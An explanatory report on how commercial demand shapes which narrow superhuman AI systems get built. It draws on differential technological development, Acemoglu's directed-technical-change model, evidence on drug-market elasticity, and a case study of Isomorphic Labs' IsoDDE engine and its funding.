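# How commercial demand decides which narrow superhuman AI systems get built

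## The claim and the terms it uses

Commercial demand helps determine which artificial intelligence (AI) systems developers build. Drug companies pay for systems that predict how molecules will behave, chip makers pay for systems that lay out circuits, and trading firms and advertisers pay for systems that predict prices and clicks. Diplomats, treaty inspectors and mediators could also use specialised systems, but they buy very few. Some of the literature on AI policy links this pattern to safety. The argument is that if developers build what customers will pay for, tools that bring serious harm closer may arrive early, and tools that help rivals reach and keep agreements may arrive late.

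Whether the claim is true depends on a chain of smaller claims, some better supported than others, and on how we define a few terms that people use loosely.

### The terms

A *narrow system* is an AI system that its developers build and train for one kind of task, such as predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. *Superhuman* means better at the stated task than the best human experts, by a stated measure. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is superhuman by the accepted measure, which is winning games. In 2017 it won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. Some tasks, such as settling a border dispute, have no agreed measure, so it is unclear what would count as a superhuman system for them.

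A *general-purpose model* learns from broad data, and its users can adapt it to many tasks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the familiar example. The line between general and narrow systems is blurry in practice, since a company can train a language model further on contracts and sell the result as a contract checker. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the most powerful models today are general-purpose and that people could do a wide range of things with them, good and bad. This complicates any claim about demand for narrow systems, because money that a drug company spends on a general model may also improve the mediator's tool.

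A *hazard-adjacent capability* is one that people build for a legitimate use but that also makes serious harm easier to cause. Fist and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up medical research across the board, which could also help somebody engineer a biological weapon. It is called "adjacent" because the capability may not be enough to cause the harm by itself. If a model proposes toxic molecules, somebody still has to make the substance and deliver it, and how much work the model saves them varies from case to case.

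A *coordination-relevant capability* helps parties with differing interests find, check or keep an agreement. An example would be an AI arms inspector's ability to examine a rival's secret facility and report only whether the rival was keeping the treaty.

### The four steps

With those words in place, the claim goes like this:

1. What buyers will pay for a capability sets how much developers invest in it.
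2. What developers invest sets which narrow systems reach superhuman level.
3. The systems that buyers pay for lie nearer to serious hazards than the systems that few buyers want.
4. So hazard-adjacent capabilities arrive before coordination-relevant ones.

Investment follows willingness to pay, in AI as in other industries. But what people will pay for something can be far less than its combined value to all of them. A verification system that prevented a war would benefit whole continents, but its maker could charge a few governments at most. Fist and colleagues argue on these grounds that many benefits of AI may come slowly, or never, if only commercial incentives drive them. Some applications are public goods, which markets tend to undersupply, and others are risky and need a lot of money up front. Their examples include AI that automatically re-runs scientific studies to check the results,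 and research into medical treatments that nobody can patent.

Expecting investment to produce superhuman performance assumes that money is the scarce input. It often is, but a developer with a large budget, no training data and no way to tell good answers from bad ones may get nowhere, however much buyers want the product.

Unlike the two steps before it, step 3 has to be checked by comparing the products that sell with those that don't, because no economic theory implies that profitable systems are dangerous. There are obvious counterexamples, since companies pay good money to defend their networks. Fist and colleagues add that many offensive uses of AI have a defensive counterpart. A system that can break into computers, for example, can also find the holes for their owners to patch. However, they see no law in economics or computer science that makes defence keep pace with offence. That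 is a reason to worry about the order in which capabilities arrive, but it doesn't establish that paying customers systematically favour the dangerous ones.

The conclusion also needs a premise that the four steps leave out, that the two kinds of capability are about equally hard to build. If checking a treaty were technically easy and designing a pathogen very hard, the treaty checker could arrive first on a tiny budget. If the reverse were true, the treaty checker would arrive second even if governments spent as freely as drug companies, and demand would have had little to do with the order.

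### Whether or when

"Demand decides" can mean that demand determines whether anyone ever builds a system (the strong version) or only when someone builds it (the weak version).

The strong version of the claim is that what sells will get built and what does not sell won't. The usual source for the first half is *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. With many independent powers in the world and limited surveillance, people would evade a ban, at least where the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. Many narrow AI systems meet that condition because they run on modest hardware, but the largest general-purpose models largely fail to, since they need scarce chips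 and enormous data centres. Nuclear power may be a counterexample, since public opposition seems to have stalled some commercially promising types of reactor without an outright ban.

The other half of the strong version is that what does not sell will not exist. Bostrom's remark does not support this half, which is the one relevant to coordination tools, and as a general rule it looks false. Governments and charities pay for things that no market will buy. Fist and colleagues cite the example of the Human Genome Project, which the United States backed partly to keep raw gene sequences out of private patents.

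The weak version is easier to defend, and a little notation shows what it commits its defenders to. Let V be the date at which general progress in AI makes a capability viable, and let L be the delay before somebody actually builds it. The hazard-adjacent capability (h) arrives before the coordination-relevant one (c) when

V_h + L_h < V_c + L_c

Demand mainly affects L. Suppose drug companies are already waiting to buy h, so L_h is one month, while nobody has a budget for c, so L_c is eighteen months. Then c comes first only if it becomes viable more than seventeen months before h. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this the weak version could be true and still not settle the order. The seventeen-month difference in delay decides the order if the two capabilities become viable at about the same time, but not if they become viable five years apart. V and L are also easier to separate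 for a tool built on a general-purpose model than for a narrow system with its own data and training methods, where spending affects V as well.

### Where the claim comes from

Bostrom doubted that people could reliably stop a saleable technology, but he thought they could still affect how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He called the resulting policy *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, he wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities spread to many independent powers. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics to stay ahead of weapons. He thought a development that helps attack and defence equally was neutral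 for security, though it could be an advantage in the hands of a country one trusts.

Bostrom thought the order in which technologies arrive matters because earlier ones change how people cope with later ones, and the effect is not symmetric. He thought an AI far beyond human intelligence would help the world handle nanotechnology, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the dangers of such an AI. In the same paper, he describes the reduction of existential risk as a global public good whose cost all countries should ideally share. Bostrom did not make a claim about which AI products get funded, but his paper contains the premises for one. Commerce pushes some technologies forward more or less irresistibly, and protective technologies have no obvious funder.

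Twenty years later, in *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggested that research funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies consider the idea. They named synthetic biology and AI as fields where it looked especially promising.

The version closest to the four steps comes from Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which the research organisation Forethought published in March of that year. Their thesis is that some AI applications would help humanity get through the dangers that AI itself creates, and that people can bring those applications forward instead of waiting for them. They sort the promising ones into three clusters:

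- *Epistemic* applications help people see problems coming and think clearly about them. Examples are forecasting systems, fact-checkers and tools for moral and philosophical reflection.
- *Coordination-enabling* applications help groups with different interests work together. Here they list automated negotiation, tools that verify or enforce treaties, and "structured transparency", meaning monitoring that could show, for instance, that nobody is building a weapon without exposing everything else.
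- *Risk-targeted* applications deal with one specific danger: automated research into AI safety, better information security, and monitoring for pandemic pathogens.

Most coordination-relevant capabilities belong in the middle cluster. The clusters do not exactly match what the market neglects. Information security is a large business, and many firms would pay for a good forecast.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect firms to develop valuable applications soon after they become viable, and they find it hard to imagine speeding up an important one by decades. But they also write that "the market has gaps, and needs time to work". Money and talent are flowing into AI because it has more opportunities than people pursuing them, so at any given moment some applications are short of both. The two authors think outsiders might speed up the most obviously lucrative or fashionable applications by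 only weeks or months. For applications that have weaker incentives, are harder to picture or are blocked by something else, the speedup could be many months or even years. These ranges are judgements, offered without data. If they are right, the strong version is false, and they give a rough size for L in the weak one.

When AI is improving fast, a few months matter because they can separate quite different levels of capability, and a small push could reverse the order in which two important capabilities arrive. A protective tool might then arrive shortly before the matching threat instead of shortly after it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add in a footnote that order isn't all that matters, since people also need time to build other systems on top of the tool. Pathogen monitoring that is ready only a week before the pathogen would help very little.

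Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up protective tools to slowing down risky ones, a narrower programme than Bostrom's. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the reasons. One team can build a negotiation tool without asking anyone's permission. If one investor drops a profitable but risky product, another can pick it up, so delay tends to need wide agreement. According to the same appendices, though, the gains from deliberate speed-ups may fade as the market catches up. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought the opportunity was large enough that perhaps 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk should make it a focus immediately.

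Forethought's later work qualifies this claim. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) also treats the order of AI's big effects as something people may be able to change, but it lists incentives and investment as one consideration alongside technical requirements, the speed of adoption and deliberate effort by funders. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* finds clear commercial reasons to adopt faster and cheaper negotiation, arbitration and facilitation of group decisions, but expects slower uptake in diplomacy. It also doubts that commercial incentives alone will pay for confidential monitoring, where the initial investment may be large and the benefits go to almost everyone. On this account, the shortage has less to do with coordination than with who the customer is, although the size of the market for negotiation tools is disputed.

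### Coordination tools in the wrong hands

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn against assuming, as the argument has so far, that coordination-relevant capabilities are good. Better coordination tools could also help small cliques gain power and hold it at everyone else's expense. Tools for making binding commitments worry them in particular. A system that is certain to carry out what its owner has promised makes both treaties and threats more believable. Rivals might then race to be the first to extort the others. Humanity could also bind itself to choices before it knows enough to choose well.

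The Forethought sketches list the abuses more directly: price-fixing, crime rings, coup plots, and AI companies colluding against the rest of society. Confidential channels are the most open to abuse, since the secrecy that lets two governments explore a concession would also help two firms fix a price. By the definitions above, a tool that provides such a channel is both coordination-relevant and hazard-adjacent, so step 3 cannot simply assign it to one category.

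Forethought responds by backing particular designs rather than coordination technology in general. It expects that someone will eventually build these tools anyway, possibly with less care, and it judges that some of them have low potential for misuse, such as group facilitation that everyone involved can inspect. But it is not yet confident which designs are best to push, and says it has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

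## How expected revenue steers research

The economic theory of *directed technical change* explains how profits, prices and past discoveries steer research towards one technology rather than another. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks argued that when an input such as labour becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Later economists modelled companies that compare the profits on offer in different fields and choose their research accordingly. Most of the evidence comes from medicines, energy and machinery. It supports the general idea, but estimates of how strongly research responds to revenue vary widely, and AI differs from medicine in important ways.

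### Two fields and one pool of scientists

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) sets out a simple model of this process, with two technologies that do similar jobs, such as preventing a disease and curing it, and a fixed number of scientists who can work on either. A scientist who invents something owns the business that sells it, so scientists choose the technology where an invention earns more.

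Those earnings are the profit on each sale times the number of sales. In the model, the price is (1 + μ) times the cost of making one more unit, where μ is the *markup*. Imitators who can make the same thing less efficiently limit the markup. Close imitators therefore lower *appropriability*, the share of an innovation's value that its builder can collect as revenue. Sales depend on the size of the market and on the prices of other inputs, such as fuel for an engine. A higher markup reduces sales, but under fairly weak conditions the extra profit on each sale more than makes up for the loss, and scientists move into the field.

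Once one field moves ahead, its product becomes plentiful and cheap, so the next invention there earns less. How far the price falls depends on σ (sigma), the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily the economy switches between the two technologies. (Strictly, it measures switching between the two kinds of labour that work with them.) If the technologies are close substitutes, many buyers switch to the cheaper one, so its price doesn't fall far. The leading field also has more past discoveries to build on, which makes further progress there easier. This is *path dependence*, and δ (delta) measures its strength, from 0 for none to nearly 1.

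Let n be the level of technology in field 2 divided by the level in field 1. Acemoglu's equations imply that as n grows, the relative profit on an invention in field 2 shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/σ), while a scientist's relative productivity there grows in proportion to n^δ. Multiplying the two gives the payoff to research in field 2 relative to field 1:

relative payoff = A × n^(δ − 1/σ)

Here A stands for everything else: relative market size, markups, input prices and how hard the research is.

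Research settles in both fields if δ is below 1/σ, and in only one if δ is above it. If σ is 1.5, 1/σ is about 0.67, and doubling n cuts the relative profit on an invention in field 2 by 37 per cent. With δ at 0.2, relative productivity rises by 15 per cent, so the payoff drops by more than a quarter and scientists drift back to field 1. With δ at 0.8, productivity rises by 74 per cent, so the payoff goes up by about 10 per cent and more scientists join field 2, which was already ahead.

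So when δ is below 1/σ, falling prices correct any imbalance and research continues in both fields. In the version of the model that runs over time, all the scientists work in the lagging field until it catches up to its stable share. When δ is above 1/σ, almost any starting point eventually leads to one technology advancing while the other stands still, and an early lead can outweigh a larger market.

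In the stable case, scientists stop moving when the relative payoff equals 1, which happens at n = A^(σ/(1 − δσ)). With σ = 1.5 and δ = 0.2, the exponent is about 2.14, so doubling A makes n more than four times as large.

### The market's mix and the best mix

Acemoglu compared this outcome with what a planner would choose who cared about everyone's welfare. The planner can move scientists between fields but can't change prices. Unlike the scientists, the planner counts all the income that a technology creates and not only the inventor's profit, and also counts *externalities*, the benefits and harms that fall on people who are not party to the sale. When δ is below 1/σ, the best mix of technologies compares with the market's mix as follows:

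n_best / n_market = [ (μ2/μ1)^−1 × (1 + μ2)/(1 + μ1) × (1 − τ2)/(1 − τ1) ]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Tau (τ) is the harm an advance does to outsiders, as a fraction of the income it creates. A negative τ means outsiders benefit. A result below 1 means the market puts too much research into field 2.

Market size does not appear in the formula, because a larger market gives the planner and the scientists equal reason to invest. So diplomatic tools do not necessarily get too little research just because drug companies outspend foreign ministries. In this model, research is distorted toward commercial tools only if their makers can charge higher markups, or if outsiders gain more (or suffer less) from diplomatic tools. Both conditions are plausible for a treaty-checking system, since its few buyers can bargain down the price and most of the benefit goes to others.

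In an invented example, field 2 is a commercial AI tool with a markup of 0.30 and field 1 is a coordination tool with a markup of 0.15, with σ = 1.5, δ = 0.2 and no externalities. The first factor in the brackets is 0.5. The second is 1.30/1.15, or about 1.13, which partly offsets the first because high prices leave too few people using field 2's products and make some extra progress there worthwhile. Their product is 0.565, which raised to the power 2.14 gives about 0.29. The market therefore tilts towards field 2 about 3.4 times too far.

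If the commercial tool harms outsiders (τ2 = 0.2) and the coordination tool helps them (τ1 = −0.2), the third factor becomes 0.8/1.2. The result falls to about 0.12, so the market's tilt is about 8 times too great. Much of this comes from the amplifier, without which the tilt would be 2.7 times too great. Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.4 would make it 39 times too great. Applying the formula to AI therefore requires good estimates of σ and δ, and Acemoglu's estimates are for other industries.

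He drew them from data on automation patents in countries with ageing workforces, medical articles on diseases with different burdens, and car makers' patents under different fuel prices.

| Field 2 against field 1 | σ | δ | What sets the fields apart | Best mix ÷ market's mix | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation against tools that make workers more productive | 1.69 | 0.23 | Harm of 0.07 to displaced workers | 0.82 | about 1% |
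| Curing disease against preventing it | 1.10 | 0.07 | Markups of 1.70 and 0.46 | 0.43 | 5–6% of health care consumption |
| Fossil-fuel against clean technology | 2.73 | 0.19 | Harm of 0.13 from climate damage in the US | 0.44 | 2–3% |

The harm in the energy case is less than twice the harm from automation, yet the tilt is much larger, mainly because clean and fossil-fuel technologies are easier to substitute for each other. If the planner counts climate damage worldwide, τ rises to 0.94 and the best mix contains almost no fossil-fuel research. In all three cases δ is below 1/σ, so research should continue in both fields.

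Acemoglu called these results suggestive, and some of the inputs are rough. The values of σ and δ for health, for instance, come from research on diseases in general rather than from comparisons of cures with prevention. The formula also holds τ constant, although τ depends on prices that would change with the mix, so it works best when distortions are small. It may therefore fit coordination tools poorly, since nearly all of their value could go to outsiders.

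There is little direct evidence on markups. Acemoglu knew of only one relevant study, by Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), on cancer drugs. They found that research strongly favours late-stage treatments. US patents last for a fixed term, which makes these treatments more profitable than early treatment or prevention.

### Tests from medicines

Economists have much better evidence on market size, especially for medicines, because regulators record every new drug and its use. But a good drug enlarges its own market, so when sales and invention are linked, either could be causing the other.

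Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the US population. They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey from the late 1990s to estimate how much each age group spent on each category. They then held those spending patterns fixed and let only the size and income of the age groups change between 1970 and 2000. As the baby boomers aged, the potential market grew for some categories and shrank for others, for reasons unrelated to drug research.

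According to Acemoglu's later summary, the published version found that a 1 per cent larger market went with about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs. Economists call the ratio of these two percentages the *elasticity of innovation*. A draft from January 2004 put it at 5.1, and the estimate stayed close to 5 when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for federal research funding, the years of life lost to each disease, and earlier trends in each category. Companies also seemed to plan ahead, since approvals of non-generic drugs tracked market size five years ahead more closely than current market size.

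*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) found a much weaker response. The researchers counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active substance is new, and looked at worldwide sales instead of US demographics alone. According to their 2011 draft, they used population and disease prevalence to isolate the part of revenue that new drugs could not have caused. The published elasticity is 0.23, so a market 10 per cent larger brings about 2.3 per cent more new drugs. On average, it takes $2.5 billion of extra revenue to support one more drug. Dubois and colleagues found that plausible, because a new drug then cost $800 million to $1 billion to develop, and making and distributing it used up about half of the revenue.

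Another test came in 2006, when Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, began to cover prescription drugs through a programme called Part D. This raised demand most for the kinds of drug that older people take. Blume-Kohout and Sood (2013) studied the effect on research. *The Relationship between Health Insurance and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, a review of such studies, reports that the programme led to more clinical trials as older people used more drugs. Trials respond sooner than approvals do, but many fail, so a rise in trials need not bring an equal rise in new medicines.

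*Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* offers weaker support. It compares pharmaceutical innovation with innovation elsewhere in ten overlapping four-year periods around the law that created Part D. Pharmaceutical innovation rose clearly in the 2004–2007 period but not in the 2002–2005 period, and the financial crisis makes the later periods hard to interpret. Because the paper tests ten periods, a clear result in one could be partly luck.

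### Why the estimates differ

An elasticity of 4 is about seventeen times as large as one of 0.23. Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* and proposed 0.25 to 1.5 as a reasonable range for the long-run response to US revenue. They agree that lower revenue leads to less research, but think a sceptic could reasonably question every existing estimate.

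Filson and colleagues give little weight to studies that simply compare high-revenue types of drug with low-revenue ones, because a promising area of science can produce both more discoveries and more revenue. That makes it look as if the revenue caused the discoveries. Studies of the whole industry over time have a similar problem, since a breakthrough in laboratory methods may coincide with growing demand. Filson and colleagues prefer studies that follow many types of drug over time, as both market-size studies did, or that model companies' decisions explicitly. So poor method alone does not explain the gap between the two market-size estimates, 4 and 0.23.

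Counting only the most original drugs doesn't narrow the gap much either. When Acemoglu and Linn counted only new molecules, the estimate was still 4.35. Using the population of rich countries in general instead of the US alone lowered it to 3.4, which closes only a small part of the gap.

Statistical uncertainty explains more of the difference between the two studies. The draft estimate of 5.1 has a standard error of 2.2, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.7 to 9.5, a range that overlaps with the one Filson and colleagues consider reasonable. The studies also look closer when their results are expressed in dollars. Acemoglu and Linn calculated very roughly that $1 billion of extra revenue would bring in one more drug, compared with $2.5 billion in the later study.

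Moving research between fields is also different from increasing the total. Acemoglu and Linn measured how drugs shifted between categories, after removing any rise or fall that all categories shared. When they left the shared changes in, the estimate dropped from 5.1 to 0.4. Companies may find it easy to switch from one disease to another but hard to expand research as a whole. Acemoglu and Linn warned that other factors contributed to the drop, including swings in how quickly regulators approved drugs. If the switching explanation is right, though, the larger estimate is more relevant to the order in which capabilities arrive, at least where the same people could build either one.

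Finally, the two teams made different assumptions about competition. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the best drug in a category takes the whole market until a better one replaces it. Dubois and colleagues objected that several drugs for the same condition usually sell side by side. They added that companies in a growing market may compete by making better products rather than launching more of them, which would keep the number of new drugs low. They also thought a low elasticity made sense if easy discoveries were running out and approval was becoming more expensive.

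Any claim about how demand affects research depends heavily on which estimate of elasticity is used. Suppose that one capability has a market a hundred times larger than another, and that the elasticity is constant over that range. The larger market would attract about three times as many new products if the elasticity were 0.25, and a thousand times as many if it were 1.5. Nobody has tested the relationship over such a range, so these figures only illustrate that "research follows revenue" is not very informative without an estimate of how closely it does so.

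### What carries over to AI

The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI, because it appears in industries that have little in common. Acemoglu cites Hanlon's study of the American Civil War, when a naval blockade cut British mills off from American cotton. Inventors patented many new spinning machines that could handle Indian cotton, but patents for weaving, which the shortage did not affect in the same way, did not jump. Acemoglu also reports that medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Advocates of coordination tools fear that researchers will likewise neglect these tools, however much they are needed, if nobody will pay for them.

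Whether the effect is as large in AI is much less clear. Both market-size studies counted products, but what makes a system superhuman is how well it performs. If AI companies respond to a larger market by making one system much better, as Dubois and colleagues suggested drug makers might, a count of new products would not show the improvement. AI also has no equivalent of the drug regulator's list, which covers thirty years of comparable products in stable categories.

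AI companies may also respond to demand faster than drug companies, because they can adapt an existing model to a new use in months, while a drug can take fifteen years to go from first research to sale. But this faster response may be limited to the later stages of the work. Acemoglu and Linn found that drug approvals followed the US market but patents, which companies file five to ten years earlier, did not. This may be a measurement problem, since their patent data matched the drug categories poorly. But they also suggested that companies may respond more to profit late in the research process than at the start. If the same is true of AI, demand would mostly shorten the time between a capability becoming viable and somebody building it, and would do less to make it viable sooner.

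Acemoglu's model fits AI less well when the two fields don't compete for the same customers. Prevention and cure are partial substitutes, but nobody buys a drug-design system in place of a treaty-checking system, so σ for that pair should be low. Lowering it to 0.5 in the invented example, with the other numbers unchanged, shrinks the market's tilt from 8 times to 1.7 times. In the model, neglecting a field makes its product scarce, which raises the price and brings scientists back. That correction may fail for treaty verification, because a shortage raises the price only if somebody has the money and the authority to buy. Where no such buyer exists, the problem is the missing market rather than the amplifier, and the formula does not capture it well.

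Data, software and trained staff build up in the fields that already earn money, which would make path dependence strong (a high δ), but general-purpose models spread progress across fields, which would make it weak. In the model that runs over time, a δ of 0 means each field learns as much from the other field's discoveries as from its own. Even then, the market in the example with σ at 1.5 is still tilted about 4 times too far, so shared progress reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

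The fixed pool of scientists is another simplification. AI has attracted much more money and many more people, so one use can grow without shrinking another, although the most skilled researchers can still work on only one thing at a time. Acemoglu himself thinks that beliefs as well as profit have shaped the field. Many AI researchers prize matching human performance, and he argues that this goal and the influence of dominant companies have pushed AI too far towards replacing workers instead of helping them.

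### Company research and university research

If revenue steers AI research, companies should study a narrower range of subjects than universities do, and those subjects should be closer to what sells. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) tested this using papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a public repository. It used software to sort the AI papers into several hundred topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread across the topics and how different the topics were. The data end before chatbots made large language models a mass-market product, so the study covers only the earlier deep-learning boom.

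The variety of AI research grew quickly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. Papers with at least one company author covered a narrower range of topics than other papers on all nine versions of the measures of variety. Companies wrote relatively more about advertising, recommendation systems and the chips that train large models, while university researchers wrote relatively more about medical scans, patient care, epidemics, and law and ethics. But university researchers also wrote relatively more about self-driving vehicles and the security of connected devices, which have large commercial markets, so commercial demand alone does not explain the split.

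The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations from 2018 to 2020, adjusting for how many papers each published. Companies had narrower research in most versions of the analysis, but only five of the eighteen estimates were more than twice their standard error. Some leading American universities, including Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft.

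Those universities also worked closely with companies. About 60 per cent of company papers had a co-author from a university or other educational institution, and company papers averaged 26 citations, against 14 for other papers. If academics follow companies in choosing what to study, comparing the two groups understates how far commercial demand has shaped the field. Klinger and colleagues suspected that they do, but could not tell from their data whether companies had changed what academics study or had sought out academics who already shared their interests.

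## Drug discovery and chip design: paid for by better products

AI systems for drug discovery and chip design produce designs, and whoever owns a design can turn it into a product. A drug company can patent a new molecule, which stops rivals from copying it for years. A chip maker can sell a faster chip or use it to run its own computers more cheaply. The builder of the AI system can therefore make money even if nobody pays for the system itself. How much the builder keeps depends on whether it sells the product, takes a share of somebody else's product, or only rents out the software.

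### What Isomorphic's engine does

Alphabet, Google's parent, launched the London company Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI. The company builds on AlphaFold, a series of Google DeepMind systems that learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on a public archive of known structures.

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. To design one, chemists want to know where on the protein a molecule could attach, how it would sit there and how tightly it would hold. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, mainly predicts how the molecule would sit. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says its Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, announced in February 2026, can predict all three.

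IsoDDE can find a protein's *pockets*, the hollows where a small molecule could bind, from nothing more than its sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that make it up. If a chemist also enters a candidate molecule, IsoDDE predicts where the atoms will be when the molecule binds to the protein and estimates how strongly it will bind. The chemist can then change the molecule and try again without making anything in a laboratory. IsoDDE also predicts how antibodies, the large proteins behind many newer drugs, attach to their targets.

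The test results come from Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), a technical report. Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives these figures from it:

| Task | Measure | IsoDDE | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a molecule to a protein, in the cases least like the training data | Share correct | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
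| Fitting an antibody to its target | Share of high quality | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Estimating binding strength, first test set | Correlation with experiment | 0.85 | Physics simulation: 0.78 |
| Estimating binding strength, second test set | Correlation with experiment | 0.73 | Physics simulation: 0.72 |
| Finding pockets | Score out of 1 | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Finding pockets that open only when a molecule binds | Score out of 1 | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

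The gain in the first row matters most commercially, because companies looking for new drugs often work on proteins that nobody has studied closely. IsoDDE barely beats physics simulation on the second test set, but simulation needs a lot of computing time and a structure from a laboratory experiment. IsoDDE doesn't need that structure, and Isomorphic says it takes a fraction of the time and cost. In the last row, IsoDDE does better than P2Rank, a widely used free program, but its score is low, so some of the work is still hard.

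One of Isomorphic's examples involves cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. For 15 years, researchers thought cereblon had one main pocket where a drug could attach. Then a laboratory team found a second, hidden pocket. IsoDDE located both pockets from the protein's sequence alone. But Isomorphic ran this test after the discovery, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction confirmed later.

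Scientists who build competing tools were impressed but could not check much. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, told a *Nature* reporter that IsoDDE was a major advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but that outsiders knew none of the details. DeepMind had described earlier versions of AlphaFold in journals and made them available to other researchers, whereas Isomorphic has no plans to reveal how IsoDDE works. The Pharma Letter notes that nobody has independently replicated the results.

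### A secret engine and a free imitation

Keeping the method secret protects Isomorphic's lead only if rivals can't work it out themselves. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to drug companies' private structural data, and that outsiders could not tell how much such data had helped. If it helped a lot, rivals without the same contacts might stay behind. But Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still making large gains with public data.

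An open-source project gave some support to Corso's view. In July 2026, five months after Isomorphic's announcement, the OpenDDE Project released a model that anyone can use or adapt, described in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026). OpenDDE was right on 70 per cent of the antibody cases in FoldBench, a public test set. Isomorphic had reported 75.6 per cent for IsoDDE and 47.9 per cent for AlphaFold 3. If the two teams ran the test in the same way, the free model closed about four fifths of the gap between AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE.

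The OpenDDE Project claims that its model matches IsoDDE's accuracy, although it also mentions a remaining gap. The model so far predicts only structures, and the project plans to add estimates of binding strength later. Still, the project did most of the training on 400 graphics processors, a small cluster by the standards of large AI companies.

In Acemoglu's model, close imitators hold down the markup an inventor can charge. A free program that does most of what IsoDDE does would therefore make it hard for Isomorphic to charge much for predictions. But it would not weaken a patent on a molecule Isomorphic had already designed, so the company has a strong reason to sell drugs, or shares in drugs, instead of software.

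### Who pays Isomorphic

Companies that only supply design software have kept a small part of the money that drugs bring in. David Wainer's Hindustan Times column *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* gives the example of Schrödinger, which has spent decades supplying drug makers with software that simulates how molecules interact. Its market value was under $2 billion in November 2026. Wainer thinks this helps explain why Isomorphic is building its own operation to take drugs through clinical trials.

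Isomorphic also designs molecules for larger companies. In January 2024, Eli Lilly paid it $45 million at the start of a partnership and Novartis paid $37.5 million, according to The Pharma Letter. Lilly could pay up to $1.7 billion more, and Novartis up to $1.2 billion, if the work reaches agreed milestones. Both would also pay royalties on sales of any drug that reached the market. Novartis also covers some research costs, and in February 2025 it added up to three more programmes. Johnson & Johnson joined in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. In that partnership, Isomorphic does the design work on computers, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory experiments and develops the drugs.

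The two disclosed upfront payments total $82.5 million, less than 3 per cent of the maximum excluding royalties. This is normal for the industry, where drug companies pay a little to try a design system and much more if its designs become medicines. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, found that several partnerships with advertised values of at least $5 billion in 2025 included only 2 per cent upfront.

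Nearly all of Isomorphic's known funding has come from investors instead. The company raised $600 million in March 2025, its first outside money. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $2.1 billion on 12 May 2026, and the company announced $5 billion more on 17 November. According to BioSpace, the latest round was the industry's largest ever and brought the total to at least $7.7 billion. That is more than ninety times what Lilly and Novartis paid upfront.

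The first step of the argument, that buyers' willingness to pay sets investment, needs a small correction for drug discovery. Investors are paying for AI systems now because they expect patients, insurers and governments to buy drugs that do not exist yet. The systems get funded even if that expectation is wrong.

They also have a theory about why the money will improve it. Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia Capital, a lead investor in the November round, said in an interview carried by NDTV that Isomorphic had identified *scaling laws*, regular patterns in how a model improves with more computing power and data. The OpenDDE Project reports a similar pattern across several models, but with smaller gains at each step. Its comparison is rough, since the models come from different teams and differ in more than size.

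### Investment across the industry

Other AI drug companies have also raised large sums, although the published totals measure different things. UA.News' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion for AI drug development*, citing CNBC, reports that the data company Dealroom counted a record $23.2 billion of investment in drug-discovery start-ups in 2026. That figure may include companies that don't use AI. If it includes both of Isomorphic's rounds that year, they make up about 30 per cent of it.

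PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a much larger total for just the first half of 2026, but it includes licensing deals as well as investment. If it counts those deals at their advertised value, much of the money may never be paid. BioPharma Dive, which tracks companies backed by 26 venture capital firms, counted $9.1 billion for biotechnology of all kinds in the same six months.

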